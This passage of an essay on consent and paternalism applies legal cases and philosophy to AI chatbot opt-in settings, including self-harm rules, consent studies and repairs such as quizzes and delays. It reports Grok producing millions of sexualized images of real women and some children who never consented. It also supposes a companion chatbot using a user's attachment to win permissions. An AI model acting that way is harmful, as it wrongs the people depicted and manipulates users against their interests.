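
Under section 228 of the German Criminal Code, a person who injures someone with consent acts unlawfully only if the act offends against *gute Sitten*, or good morals. But German judges have largely turned this into a test of how dangerous the act is. In 2004, the Federal Court of Justice considered the case of a man whose partner had died after he choked her during sex at her request. It held that sadomasochistic injuries are not immoral as such, but become so when the act puts the consenting person in concrete danger of death. In 2013, it found prearranged brawls between groups of young men immoral because they had no rules that could reliably stop the fight from escalating.

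The High Court of Justiciary's *Note of Appeal by Sean Kirkup against HMA* (2025) describes a draft clause that would have given Scotland a severity test, legalizing consensual acts for sexual gratification if they were unlikely to cause serious injury. The Scottish Government did not take the clause forward.

These legal systems agree that consent has a limit, but disagree about whether an injury as minor as a bruise can fall beyond it. A provider would find the American version easier to turn into a product rule, because the provider would have to estimate how severe the harm could be but not judge whether the user's reasons were good.

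### Why consent might run out

Hyams (2011), in *When Consent Doesn't Work*, tries to derive the limit on consent from people's rights, without deciding what is good for them, and partly succeeds. He separates limits on how someone comes to consent from limits on what they can consent to. For the first kind he uses two principles: nobody should gain by violating another person's rights or threatening to, and nobody should lose by being the victim. If I push you into a deep hole and you agree to pay me a million pounds for a rope, treating your agreement as valid would let me profit from the push. Your agreement is therefore invalid, and the money is still yours even after you hand it over.

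This explains why consent fails when it is obtained by threats, or by deceit where people have a right to the truth. It doesn't explain *BM*, because nobody pressured the customers. Hyams uses paternalism to explain limits on what people can consent to, such as the widely held belief that nobody can consent to torture. Such limits stop people from agreeing to things that are never, or hardly ever, good for them.

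An anti-paternalist will focus on the words "hardly ever". The customers in *BM* wanted the procedures, had full information and suffered no complications, so a ban would have overruled them for the sake of other people who might choose badly. Feinberg would ask why their choices should be restricted for that reason. The rule may be a sensible policy, but it is hard to tell the man who wants his tongue split that it is a way of respecting him.

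Hyams also observes, more usefully for settings pages, that the competence required for consent seems to rise with the stakes. A little girl can agree to buy a chocolate mouse, but she may also need her parents' agreement to have surgery. If the required information and freedom from pressure rise with the stakes too, then "nobody can consent to that" will often mean that hardly anyone is competent, informed and free enough from pressure to give valid consent. That is a soft paternalist claim, which Feinberg could accept.

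Vera Bergelson, an American scholar of criminal law, appeals to dignity instead. In "The Right to Be Hurt" (2007) and later work, she criticizes the existing rules as moralistic and would give consent a much larger role. But she thinks an injury can wrong someone in two ways, by violating their rights and by treating them as less than a person. Consent removes the first wrong but may not remove the second. The hard case is that of Armin Meiwes, a German who killed and ate a man who had volunteered for it. On Bergelson's view, the victim's agreement should make the crime less serious but not excuse it, because Meiwes still violated his dignity by using him as food.

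It is hard to decide who should say what a person's dignity requires. Manuel Wackenheim, a Frenchman with dwarfism, earned his living in the early 1990s by letting nightclub customers throw him while he wore protective gear. In 1995, France's highest administrative court upheld a ban on the spectacle as an affront to human dignity. Wackenheim replied that dignity consisted in having a job, and that the ban had taken his away. The idea of dignity supports both sides about equally well. It more clearly supports a limit in the Meiwes case, but the man who consented there also died, and many people would want a limit for that reason alone.

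The judges themselves relied mostly on the public's interest in restraining violence. In an 1882 case about a bare-knuckle fight, Mr. Justice Hawkins said that a man may compromise his own civil rights but not the public interest. This fits the account of consent as a waiver, since the fighter gives up his own complaint but not the state's. The state still needs grounds for its complaint, however. An old reason for punishing maiming was that the king lost a soldier, which is why, on one Victorian lawyer's account, knocking out a front tooth was a maim and cutting off a nose was not. In the 1882 case, one danger to the public was that the crowd of more than a hundred people might start fighting too.

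No crowd watched the men in *Brown*, so the majority pointed to possible recruits, careless imitators and a "cult of violence". Mustill thought the argument about adult recruits was circular, because drawing people into an activity is a public harm only if the activity is already bad enough to forbid. The worry about imitators is stronger, since lawmakers do ban things that careful people could do safely, such as driving at 100 miles an hour on an empty road. But Mustill wanted evidence of how dangerous the practices were, which the court did not have.

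Athanassoulis, in *The Role of Consent in Sado-masochistic Practices*, attacks the comparison with sport. Jauncey had stressed the role of referees, but Athanassoulis replies that a man who beats up an unwilling stranger under the rules of boxing, with a referee watching, has still committed an assault. Athanassoulis concludes that consent makes sport legitimate, and that rules and referees only mark out what the players have agreed to. The example shows that consent is necessary, but not that it is sufficient. The *Alazawi* ruling suggests that English judges think it isn't, since they expect an opponent or surgeon to keep to proper standards even when the other person has consented. The men in *Brown* did, however, have limits and a code word.

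### Injuring someone and helping them

The English rule on consent is about assault, which means using force on people or making them fear immediate force. A chatbot can only supply words, and any physical act that follows is usually the user's. Words can occasionally amount to assault. In 1997, the law lords held that even silent telephone calls could be an assault if they made the victim fear immediate violence, and that a psychiatric illness could count as bodily harm. But the rule doesn't cover a companion chatbot that leaves its user lonelier, because that isn't an assault.

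The woman who switched on explicit role-play could therefore ask for a story in which characters do everything that the men in *Brown* did. No one would be injured, so section 71 would not apply. But if an app controlled a wristband that burned its wearer whenever he missed a deadline, the old cases would matter, and the app's maker would need a better defence than the wearer's opt-in.

*R v Kennedy (No 2)*, which the House of Lords decided in 2007, is the leading English case on helping someone harm himself, as opposed to injuring him directly. Simon Kennedy prepared a dose of heroin and handed the syringe to another man, who injected himself and died. A jury convicted Kennedy of manslaughter. The law lords quashed the conviction because a fully informed and responsible adult who freely takes a drug has made his own choice, and the supplier has not caused him to take it. Supplying the heroin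 was still a crime.

By the same reasoning, a chatbot that writes a fasting plan does not starve the man, because he decides at every meal whether to eat. But the principle covers only informed and responsible adults, so it would not help the provider much if the plan misinformed him or if he were 15. It can also stop applying partway through. In *R v Evans* (2009), a woman had supplied heroin to her 16-year-old half-sister, saw that the girl was in trouble and did not call for help. The appeal judges upheld her conviction for manslaughter because a person who has helped to create a danger to life must normally take reasonable steps once she knows, or ought to know, of the danger. Although Evans was a human being who was in the room, the case supports having the chatbot urge the man to call an ambulance once he becomes confused.

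English law departs from *Kennedy* on suicide. Killing oneself has not been a crime in England since 1961, and someone who does it freely makes his own choice, just as the heroin user did. Yet under the Suicide Act 1961, a person who does something capable of encouraging or assisting a suicide, and intends to do so, can go to prison for up to 14 years, even if nobody dies. It is no defense that the other person wanted the help. Parliament added a similar offense for serious self-harm in the Online Safety Act 2023, with a maximum sentence of five years. Serious self-harm here means grievous bodily harm, so the harm must be a good deal more severe for encouragement to be a crime than for injuring someone directly to be one.

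Both offenses require intent, so they are a poor fit for a provider that wants its users to stay alive. Families have sued over suicides that involved chatbots, but under other rules. The offenses matter here because they show that a legislature can refuse to let consent excuse help, without relying on any theory about violence.

German law, by contrast, punishes killing someone at his own earnest request but generally allows helping with a freely chosen suicide. In 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a ban on organized assistance. Athanassoulis argues that it is hard to justify allowing suicide while punishing euthanasia, since a person who can validly decide to die can presumably decide to ask for help. One answer is that the helper often can't tell whether the decision is settled. Owens, Horrocks and House (2002) reviewed studies of people who had harmed themselves and survived.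 Between 0.5 and 2 percent had died by suicide within a year, and more than 5 percent after nine years. Not everyone in those studies had meant to die, but a helper who treated each act as a settled decision to die would have made many irreversible mistakes.

### Suicide and self-harm in providers' rules

AI providers have mostly agreed with the English Parliament that some serious harms cannot be consented to. OpenAI's 2025 rule against encouraging or enabling self-harm is a root-level rule, so no opt-in can override it. The model should listen, encourage the person to seek support and offer crisis resources where relevant. It may still discuss suicide as a subject, for instance with a student or a grieving friend.

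Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models gives users a little control over tone. For example, a user who wants to talk about personal troubles can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help, provided that nothing indicates a risk. Companies that build products on Claude can restrict it in many ways, but they can't stop it from directing a user to emergency services when a life is in danger.

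An anti-paternalist can fairly object that such rules treat very different people alike. A dying patient in Oregon, where doctors have been able to prescribe lethal medication to some terminally ill adults since 1997, gets the same refusal as a twenty-year-old on the night of a breakup. But Oregon also requires two doctors to confirm the diagnosis and the patient's capacity, and the patient has to ask more than once, so consent is one requirement among several, as it is in surgery. A chatbot with an opt-in setting has the patient's request but none of the other safeguards. It can reasonably explain the law, talk through the patient's fear and options, and leave the practical help to people who can examine the patient.

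### Accepting a risk and wanting the harm

Several parts of the case law apply quite easily to software. Consent obtained by fraud is invalid, whether it is for surgery or for a chatbot's behavior. The *Alazawi* ruling also applies by analogy, since a user who waives warnings has not waived competent answers. The more serious and permanent the possible damage, the more a provider should find out before it accepts a click as consent.

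English law's low threshold for harm that cannot be consented to does not transfer to AI. Judges set the limit at a lasting bruise because they were dealing with people who hit and cut each other, and because they worried about cruelty, escalation and juries. Those reasons do not justify a provider refusing to help a user with something that might bruise him, such as a beginner's boxing routine. The ban on injury for sexual pleasure applies only when someone is injured, so it does not help decide what an adult may read.

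The distinction between an injury and a risk of injury matters more. *Brown* and *Hobday* were about people who caused harm on purpose, and in *Hobday* the judges expressly left reckless harm aside. A rugby player can accept the risk of a broken neck, but he could not validly consent to a teammate breaking it on purpose. Even under section 71, a person can knowingly accept the risk of an infection. The man on the ten-day fast is also accepting a risk, because he hopes to come out of it well. For the user in OpenAI's example who wants to starve herself in secret, getting dangerously thin may be the goal rather than a risk she accepts in pursuit of something else. She and the man might eat equally little, so a chatbot would have to tell them apart by what they type.

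## The view that switching on a setting is often not valid consent

Soft paternalists accept that adults may take risks with their own lives, but they think switching on a setting is often too little to count as consent. A settings page records only that somebody moved a switch, whereas a chatbot can ask a user why she wants to starve herself. Soft paternalists doubt that someone who taps "Allow" to dismiss a pop-up is exercising the right to take risks.

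The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* adds to Mill's example of the damaged bridge that the walker speaks only Japanese, so nobody can warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back just long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he does, he may cross, even if he means to kill himself. For software, this means asking a question or explaining the setting better before it takes effect. A soft paternalist would not object if the user then understands the setting and still wants it.

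### Feinberg's sliding standard

In 1971 Feinberg set a high standard for how voluntary a choice has to be, which he borrowed from Aristotle's account of deliberate choice. Such a choice takes time, information and a clear head. He later dropped the standard because so few choices would meet it. In *Harm to Self* he listed the things that can count against a choice for one purpose or another, including threats, false beliefs, tiredness, anger, headaches and deadlines, and most people would struggle to remember a decision free of them all.

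So he required a choice to be more voluntary when the harm is more likely, more serious, or irreversible. If a friend is about to put cherry jam on his toast, thinking it's strawberry, you might mention it, but you may not stop him. If he is sprinkling arsenic on his eggs, you should stop him and find out whether he knows what it is.

Suppose a man turns on swearing in a chatbot at one in the morning, after three beers, without reading the description. At worst, he hears some rude words and turns the setting off again, so switching it on is enough consent.

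Suppose a retired man lets an AI agent move his savings between banks without asking him, to get better interest rates. Money sent to the wrong account may never come back, and he has no salary to replace it. He needs to know how much the agent can move in a day, that a fraudulent message might trick it, and that he might have to bear any loss himself. He also shouldn't make this decision after drinking. The switch may look exactly like the one that allows swearing, but tapping it is far from enough for valid consent.

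Feinberg also limited what may raise the standard for valid consent. Greater danger may raise it, and so may a person's ignorance of a safer way to get what he wants. If the retired man doesn't know that he could have the agent ask before any transfer over $500, he hasn't really chosen the riskier version. But if he knows and can't be bothered with the questions, the provider may not demand a better sort of consent just because it thinks convenience is a silly reason. It would then be imposing its own judgment of which risks are worth taking, as hard paternalists do.

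### How a click can fall short

The simplest way consent can fail is that the user doesn't know what the setting does. Until the summer of 2025, ChatGPT users could let search engines find a conversation. They had to pick a chat to share and then tick a box, according to an OpenAI statement published by Search Engine Land. The magazine *Fast Company* then found thousands of these conversations in Google's results, some with details that could help identify the user. Morris (2025) reported in *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* that OpenAI first called the label "sufficiently clear" but then withdrew the option because people could too easily share things by accident. Some users may have thought they were only making a link for a friend.

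Nobody knows how many of those users had made a mistake, and ignorance doesn't always invalidate consent. Someone who shared a pancake recipe might have ticked the box even if they had understood what it did. Feinberg, following Aristotle, separated choices made *in* ignorance from choices made *because of* it, and only the second kind clearly fails as consent. A provider can't tell from its logs whether a user didn't know what the box did or just didn't care.

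People can also understand a setting but misjudge the odds. Suppose the retired man first watches his agent make forty correct transfers and concludes that it doesn't make mistakes. An agent that got 7 percent of transfers wrong would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting forty in a row right (0.93⁴⁰ ≈ 0.05). So his forty successes can't rule out an error rate that would ruin him over a few years. He was badly wrong about the odds when he agreed, and that counts against his consent. Losing the money doesn't by itself show that his consent was defective, because people can lose bets they placed voluntarily.

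Capacity is harder for a provider to check because it comes and goes. A man with bipolar disorder, two nights into a manic episode, tells his chatbot to stop questioning his plan to remortgage the house. He is an adult and can explain exactly what the setting does, but he would not choose it a week earlier or later. Many people use chatbots when they are in distress. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that more than a million people a week have conversations with ChatGPT that show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. But distress doesn't disqualify people from every choice. Feinberg points out that someone with a headache can still decide to take an aspirin. Similarly, a grieving user can decide that she wants a gentler chatbot.

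Pressure to opt in may come from outside the product, as when a manager makes it clear that everyone on the team should let the new assistant read their email. More often it comes from the design, such as a bright "Turn on" button, a gray "Not now", and the same box again the next day. Wording can also put pressure on users. One participant in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) said they would opt out of letting a chatbot's maker train on the conversation, but decided to keep sharing after reading a description modeled on ChatGPT's. The participant may have been steered, or may have learned a relevant fact and changed their mind. To tell which, we would need to know whether the description also gave the reasons for opting out.

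The last failure is the most specific to AI. Suppose the woman with the companion chatbot has talked to it every evening for a year. One night it tells her that it misses her during the day and asks her to turn on notifications so it can message her first. The provider earns more if she does. She may want the messages, but she may also be agreeing to avoid hurting the feelings of a character she has grown fond of. The provider is using her attachment to get her permission, which makes her yes much weaker evidence of what she wants.

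### What people read before they agree

Hardly anyone reads terms of service. In an experiment from the 2010s, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 university students to join a fictitious social network whose terms required them to give up their firstborn child, and about 98 percent didn't notice. Reading all the policies for the apps one person uses would take hundreds of hours a year, according to research summarized in *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024), so skipping them is fairly sensible.

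*Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (Ma, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people would understand the terms if somebody made a real effort to explain them. The participants were 293 parents of children aged three to eight, who had to imagine that their child wanted to use a learning app. Each parent saw the app's privacy policy in one of six designs, had to scroll to the end, and then took a six-question quiz that required five correct answers to pass.

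The typical parent shown a plain policy spent ten seconds on it, and 17 percent of that group passed. About 82 percent of the same group said afterward that they understood the app's privacy terms. Highlighting the important sentences barely helped. The highest first-time pass rate, 42 percent, came from a design that showed seven illustrated slides after the policy and kept each on the screen for at least five seconds. Its advantage over the plain policy was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

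In three of the designs, parents could agree to the policy whatever their quiz score. Among those who failed the quiz, 97.3 percent agreed, compared with 96.9 percent of those who passed.

The parents who passed may simply have found the terms acceptable, so the figures don't show that understanding makes no difference. The app was also imaginary, at least for the children, and most of the people who started the study dropped out, usually near the beginning. But the figures do undermine the idea that a provider can infer understanding from a user's agreement, or from his word that he has understood. The fasting man's statement that he has read the warnings is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that he understands them.

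A privacy policy is also a hard case because it packs dozens of terms into one document, and a parent has to accept it to get an app that the child already wants. A switch labeled "Allow swearing" has a single effect that is clear from its label. The evidence that opting in is often not valid consent is therefore strongest for bundled terms and switches with complicated effects, and much weaker for a plainly labeled switch with a familiar result.

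### What the repairs can fix

If users know too little to give valid consent, telling them more could help, but much depends on what they are told. For *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) ran an experiment in July 2026 in which 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy, such as a change in the law, and was instructed to hide its aim of persuading them. Some participants saw no notice, some saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated, and some saw both the label and the chatbot's actual instructions.

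| What participants saw | Average shift toward the chatbot's side, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label, persuasive aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The label had no effect, presumably because at least 98 percent of people in every group already knew that they were talking to an AI. The aim, however, was new to them. This suggests that the notice "You are talking to an AI" would have little effect on the woman using the companion, while "We earn more when you turn this on" might have a large one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured opinions on policy, not decisions about settings, so applying their results to settings is a guess. They also warn that people may get used to such notices, and that the honesty of a notice depends on the company that writes it.

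A few participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) asked for clearer information about what a chatbot's empathy was for, and one wanted a switch to turn the empathy off. A provider could go further and request new permissions on a plain screen in the company's own name, without involving the character. The woman would still be attached to the companion, but she wouldn't have to refuse it directly.

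*Comprehension checks* catch people who don't understand and give some of them a second chance. In three of Ma and colleagues' designs, parents who failed the quiz had to review the material and try again, and couldn't consent unless they passed. Two-thirds of those who retried improved their score, but more than half of all parents in those designs still hadn't passed after the second attempt. In the slowest design, 44 percent of parents called the process a burden, compared with 17 percent for plain text. A provider that put such a quiz in front of every switch would lock out most of its customers, often from settings that could hardly hurt them. Three questions about limits, fraud and refunds seem reasonable when the retired man's savings are at stake.

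Passing a quiz doesn't show that a user fully appreciates a danger. Feinberg imagined a man who can recite the facts about heroin addiction but has only a dim sense of what they would mean for him, and thought that meeting some addicts might help him understand. A quiz also doesn't show whether a manager is pressuring the user to opt in.

A *delay* addresses different failures. If the setting takes effect only after 24 hours, a user who was drunk will be sober, and one who was angry or showing off can notice that he was. But mania can last for weeks, and a year's attachment to a companion won't fade in a day. Delays also annoy the people they are meant to help. Kwesi and colleagues asked 354 Americans who use chatbots for emotional support about nine privacy and security controls. Participants saw that an extra login step would protect them, but it made them less willing to use the chatbot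 because they didn't want an obstacle when they were upset. Delays should therefore apply to switching on riskier settings, but never to getting help.

Permissions that *expire* address the problem that a setting stays on after the user's decision is out of date. The agent that the retired man approved in March may run on a different model by September, under different terms. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) says users probably don't read such updates. If the permission lapses after 90 days, he has to decide again about the agent in its current form. If it lapses every day, he'll approve it without looking, which is an even bigger problem with agents that ask about every command.

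Making *withdrawal* easy is the simplest repair and probably the one that providers have least excuse to leave out. It lets users who have learned from experience cut some mistakes short, but it can't undo what has already happened. When OpenAI removed the search option, it still had to get the conversations out of search engines, and people who had read them still knew what they said. Participants in Kwesi and colleagues' study liked controls for deleting conversations best, but doubted that deletion would remove everything. Easy withdrawal may also make people less careful about opting in. Kwesi and colleagues cite earlier research on a "control paradox", in which people with more control over their information may end up exposing more of it.

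None of these would much help the man with bipolar disorder, who needs protection from a choice that he will make fluently and confidently. Like the fasting man, he could *bind himself in advance*. In a good month, he could tell the chatbot to keep questioning large financial plans whatever he says later, and to accept a change to this instruction only after a week's notice and after hearing from his sister. Mild versions are already available. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) describes "Study Hours", periods chosen in advance by a teenager or parent, when ChatGPT's tutoring mode comes on by default.

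Advance binding justifies following a person's earlier choice over his later one only if he was better placed to choose then. The man might have written his instructions while depressed, when every plan looked hopeless, or he might now be well and simply have changed his mind. A week's notice allows for either possibility, unlike a permanent lock.

### Is this hard paternalism in disguise?

Hardly any choice is perfectly voluntary, so a provider can find something wrong with every choice it dislikes. It can say that the man who wants erotica is lonely, the fasting man is overconfident, and the woman who wants blunt medical answers is anxious. It can then overrule all three while claiming to respect their autonomy.

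Arneson, who thinks hard paternalism is sometimes right, makes a version of this objection against Feinberg in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*. He argues that if soft paternalists keep raising the standard, their claim to defend self-determination becomes trivial. He also uses Feinberg's comparison with a sovereign state against him. A country stays sovereign even when it bases its policies on delusions, so by the same logic a competent adult should be free to choose even when ignorant and angry.

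That is a good argument against forcibly stopping someone from taking a risk by himself, but it is weaker when a provider wants to rely on his permission. International law lets a country out of a treaty if it signed under a mistake about a fact essential to its consent, provided that it didn't help cause the mistake and had no warning of it. Few people would say this insults the country's sovereignty. Similarly, asking whether the retired man understood the switch is a way to check whether the company has the permission it claims.

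Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, two American philosophers, made a subtler complaint: raising the standard with the danger already means weighing concern for the person's welfare against his right to decide. Pugh (2024), in *Capacity, Autonomy, and Risk*, offers a way around this. He imagines Joe, who needs a safe operation that could save his life. Joe has to understand the same facts whether he accepts the operation or refuses it, so it would be odd to call him capable of accepting but not of refusing. Pugh requires the same level of ability for both answers, but says that doctors should have better evidence when the stakes are higher before they decide whether Joe meets it.

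The difference changes what a suspicious provider has to do. A stricter standard can only turn more people away, but better evidence can also clear someone, as when a psychiatrist finds that a patient whom the nurses thought depressed is not. A provider that suspects mania would therefore have to take seriously the user's calm account of a plan he has been discussing for two years. Pugh admits that closer scrutiny has harms, including distress and lost self-trust, and a company that searches a user's private chats to judge his sanity would also intrude on his privacy. These harms are a reason to keep such scrutiny for the few settings that could ruin someone.

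Pugh writes about capacity, and how much a person needs to know can still vary, since there is more to know about an agent with access to a bank account than about swearing. Whichever version a provider adopts, it has to base the standard on the stakes for the user and apply it both to choices it likes and to choices it doesn't. A company is protecting itself if it demands a quiz before it will write erotica but accepts one tap for a $200 monthly subscription or for the right to train on someone's diary.

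The same standard applies to opting out. The number of questions a provider asks should depend on the risk, which can differ greatly between saying yes and saying no to the same thing. Turning the warnings back on should take one tap, and refusing to share data should be at least as easy as agreeing to it. But if an elderly woman wants to turn off a feature that calls an ambulance when she falls, the provider should take as much care as it would if she were turning on a dangerous setting.

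The retired man must also have some way to satisfy the provider that his consent is valid. Before questioning him, the provider should be able to say which answers would be enough, and it should turn the setting on if he gives them. If no answer would be enough, the provider has decided against the setting for some other reason. That reason may be a good one, such as the cost of fraud claims, and the provider is usually free to refuse. It should then tell him the actual reason rather than claim that he doesn't know what he wants.

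## The view that consent covers only the person who gives it

Suppose the retired man answers every question about his agent correctly and still wants it to transfer money without asking, but the account also holds $40,000 that belongs to his sister. He can give up his own claim to be asked first but not hers, however well he understands the setting.

People who hold this view usually believe that a user who opts in waives only his own claims, so everyone else's stay as they were. They usually also believe that his consent removes just one objection to what the provider does, so the provider may have other reasons not to do it even when nobody else is involved. Both beliefs are compatible with Mill's harm principle, which was never meant to protect conduct that harms others, such as gambling away a sister's savings.

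### What consent removes

The American legal philosopher Heidi Hurd wrote in *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996) that consent can look like magic, because a person changes what others may do just by deciding to. It turns a trespass into a dinner party and a theft into a gift. In other cases, Hurd thinks the act stays wrong in some sense, and consent gives only a "stained permission" to do it, such as when a doctor performs repeated abortions for a woman who prefers them to contraception. Hurd argues that someone who believes the woman's liberty outweighs the interests of the fetus may condemn her preference but must still accept that the doctor acts permissibly.

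But the woman's consent settles only what the doctor owes *her*. The rest of the case for permitting the act depends on the belief about liberty, and someone who rejects that belief won't change his mind on hearing that she agreed.

Healey (2018), in *Consent, Rights, and Reasons for Action*, makes a similar point with two surgeons who willingly have sex when they should be in the operating theater saving a patient. They both wrong the patient, even though neither wrongs the other. Healey, too, treats consent as waiving a claim, so it affects only indirectly whether an act is permissible overall. An act may also be wrong when no particular person has a complaint, and Healey's example is the owner of a great painting who lets someone destroy it. A software version would be a user who owns the last recordings of a dying language and tells his AI agent to delete them.

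The provider can also owe the user several duties at once. In another of Healey's examples, a patient agrees to either of two operations, and the surgeon believes one would be much better for him. If the surgeon performs the other, she wrongs him despite his consent, because she also owes him a duty of care. Similarly, if the fasting man says either of two plans for eating again would suit him, the chatbot should give him the safer one.

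Michelle Madden Dempsey, in "Victimless Conduct and the Volenti Maxim" (2013), explains consent as an *exclusionary permission*, a permission to disregard certain reasons. If Ann agrees to let Ben punch her, Ben may disregard her pain when he decides whether to do it, but he must still consider the blood that will land on a bystander's shirt, because that has nothing to do with Ann's welfare.

Healey thinks Dempsey picked the wrong kind of reason. Taking a mouth swab from a sleeping stranger requires consent, even if the stranger never finds out and comes to no harm. But someone can buy the last cinema seats without the consent of a student who needed the film for a school project, even though this may set the student back. Healey concludes that consent affects claims, not reasons of welfare. When Ann waives her claim against being punched, that claim no longer rules out Ben's punching her.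 Her pain still counts against it, though, and he still needs a good reason to do it, which her willingness doesn't provide.

If the man validly consents to a thirty-day fast, Dempsey would let the provider write the plan without weighing the damage to his heart, while Healey's account requires the provider to weigh it. Anti-paternalists will object that Healey's account brings back concern for the man's welfare. It does, but it also brings back his interest in running his own life, which will weigh more for most of what people ask a chatbot. Healey's account also seems closer to how friends behave, since a friend who agrees to help with a risky fast still cares about the man's heart after he has consented.

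### Refusing without overruling

People often call a provider paternalistic when it turns down a willing adult. Seana Shiffrin answered a similar accusation about contract law. Under the *unconscionability* doctrine, judges sometimes refuse to enforce agreements with grossly unfair terms, and critics say this treats adults like children. Shiffrin replied that a judge may refuse because she doesn't want to lend the power of the courts to someone who is exploiting another person. She can have this motive without thinking that the exploited person misunderstands his own interests.

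Shiffrin defines paternalism by its motive. It means substituting your judgment for someone else's on a matter that is theirs to decide, because you think yours is better. So a refusal can be paternalistic even if it coerces nobody, and two providers can refuse the same request for different reasons, and only one of them be paternalistic. A company that won't write explicit scenes for the companion user because its staff don't want to produce pornography isn't being paternalistic, but it would be if it refused because it thought she should spend her evenings meeting people.

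Most companies have several motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the case of a legislature that passes a law for paternalistic reasons when other reasons would have been enough to justify it. One useful test for a provider is whether it would still refuse if it were certain that the user would not be harmed. If so, it has a reason other than protecting the user.

A company can easily say "it's against our values" when its real reason is concern for the user, fear of a newspaper story, or distaste for the sort of people who ask. Its other conduct is better evidence of its motives. If it refuses on grounds of conscience to write violent erotica for a subscriber but licenses the same model to a publisher of violent erotica, conscience is probably not the reason.

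### How much harm to others is enough

As Mill admitted, purely private choices are rare. The fasting man's mother can't sleep, his colleagues cover his shifts, and taxpayers may have to pay for an ambulance. If effects like these invalidated his opt-in, almost no opt-in would be valid, and a provider could refuse whatever it liked by citing effects on third parties. So the view needs a threshold for which effects on others count, and several of the natural candidates fail.

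Whether an act causes serious harm doesn't settle whether it needs the consent of the person it affects. Ending a relationship can do more harm than a burglary, but Healey points out that a person doesn't need their partner's consent to leave. Someone who borrows a neighbor's car without asking while he is on holiday, then refills the tank and returns it undamaged, has wronged him without harming him. A test based only on the amount of harm would stop a chatbot from helping to write a breakup letter but let it make nude pictures of people who never find out.

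*Direct harm* does a little better, since it excludes the mother's sleepless nights. But an honest, scathing restaurant review hurts the chef about as directly as words can, and the chef has no right to a kinder one. Indirect harm can also be wrongful. A locksmith who hears a man say what he plans to steal, and then teaches him to open the front door, can't excuse himself by saying that the man committed the theft. The heroin supplier in *Kennedy* escaped a manslaughter conviction because the man who chose to inject was also the man who died. The burglary harms the homeowner, who isn't bound by the burglar's choice.

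Counting offense to others would set the threshold very low. As Gerald Dworkin notes in *Harm and the Volenti Principle* (2011), Feinberg thought the criminal law needed only two principles, one about harm to others and one about certain kinds of offensive conduct. Feinberg had in mind conduct such as indecency on a crowded bus, which passengers can't easily avoid. Someone disgusted by the mere thought of a stranger's private role-play can avoid the offense by thinking about something else.

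Feinberg's definition of harm suggests a better test. In *Harm to Others* (1984), he counted a setback to someone's interests as harm, for the purposes of his principle, only if it also *wronged* that person. The fasting man's mother has no claim that he eat lunch, but the children on his daughter's swim team do have a claim that he not drive them while he is close to fainting. People will still disagree about which claims they have, but that is the right question to argue about.

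Risk complicates this test. Every driver imposes some risk on strangers, so nobody could drive if strangers had a claim against any risk at all. A provider has to multiply the number of users by the chance that each will misuse a setting and the harm each misuse would do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200,000 people get access to a setting that helps with security research, and that one in 50,000 uses it for a break-in he couldn't otherwise have managed. That makes four break-ins, and the benefit of the flaws that other users find and fix might easily outweigh them. Now suppose that a biology setting has the same number of users and that misuse is 200 times rarer, at one in ten million, but that each misuse kills a million people. The expected toll is 20,000 deaths.

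Multiplying can go wrong if it starts too early, though, because enough small pleasures will together outweigh one woman's humiliation. Healey's account of claims explains why this sum is illegitimate. A surgeon may not justify taking a man's kidney by pointing to another patient's greater need, because the man's claim over his own body excludes that need from consideration instead of competing with it. Likewise, the enjoyment of a thousand users is no reason at all to undress someone in a photograph.

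So the threshold has to depend on how the harm comes about. If using a setting as offered violates someone else's claim, the user's consent can't help justify the setting. If the setting only makes it more likely that some user will violate a claim, the provider should weigh the expected harm against the setting's benefits and the burden of precautions.

### Grok and pictures of real people

A *relaxed safeguard* is a warning, refusal or filter that the provider weakens at a user's request or for a verified user. The best-known recent case involves Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. TechSpot reported that xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content in August 2025. That December, the company gave all users tools for making and editing images, according to a lawsuit described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). On Musk's social network X,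 anyone could ask Grok to alter a photo, and Grok posted the result publicly.

Spicy Mode was an opt-in, but users who made these requests on X apparently had no setting to switch on. The lack of an opt-in matters less than the lack of consent from the person in the photo.

On December 31, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. He had chosen to publish it, so it wronged nobody. Other users then asked Grok for similar pictures of people who had not agreed to them. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million Grok images on X in the nine days from December 31, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. At users' request, Grok edited photos so that women, and in some cases children, appeared undressed, in swimwear or in sexual poses. Some of the women were actresses or musicians, while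 others seemed to be ordinary users. One woman demanded that her picture come down and wrote, "I didn't give you my permission." No adult could have given permission for the children.

Several groups tried to measure the scale of Grok's sexualized image generation. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, extrapolated from a random sample of Grok's pictures, as described in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou studied a later period in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) and examined the requests as well as the pictures.

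| Estimate | Period and material | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | Dec. 31 – Jan. 8; 4.4 million images | Two AI models sorted 525,000 images, and people checked a selection | At least 1.8 million sexualized images of women (41 percent) |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | From Dec. 29, 11 days; 4.6 million images | Random sample of 20,000, scaled up | About 3 million sexualized images of men, women or children (65 percent) |
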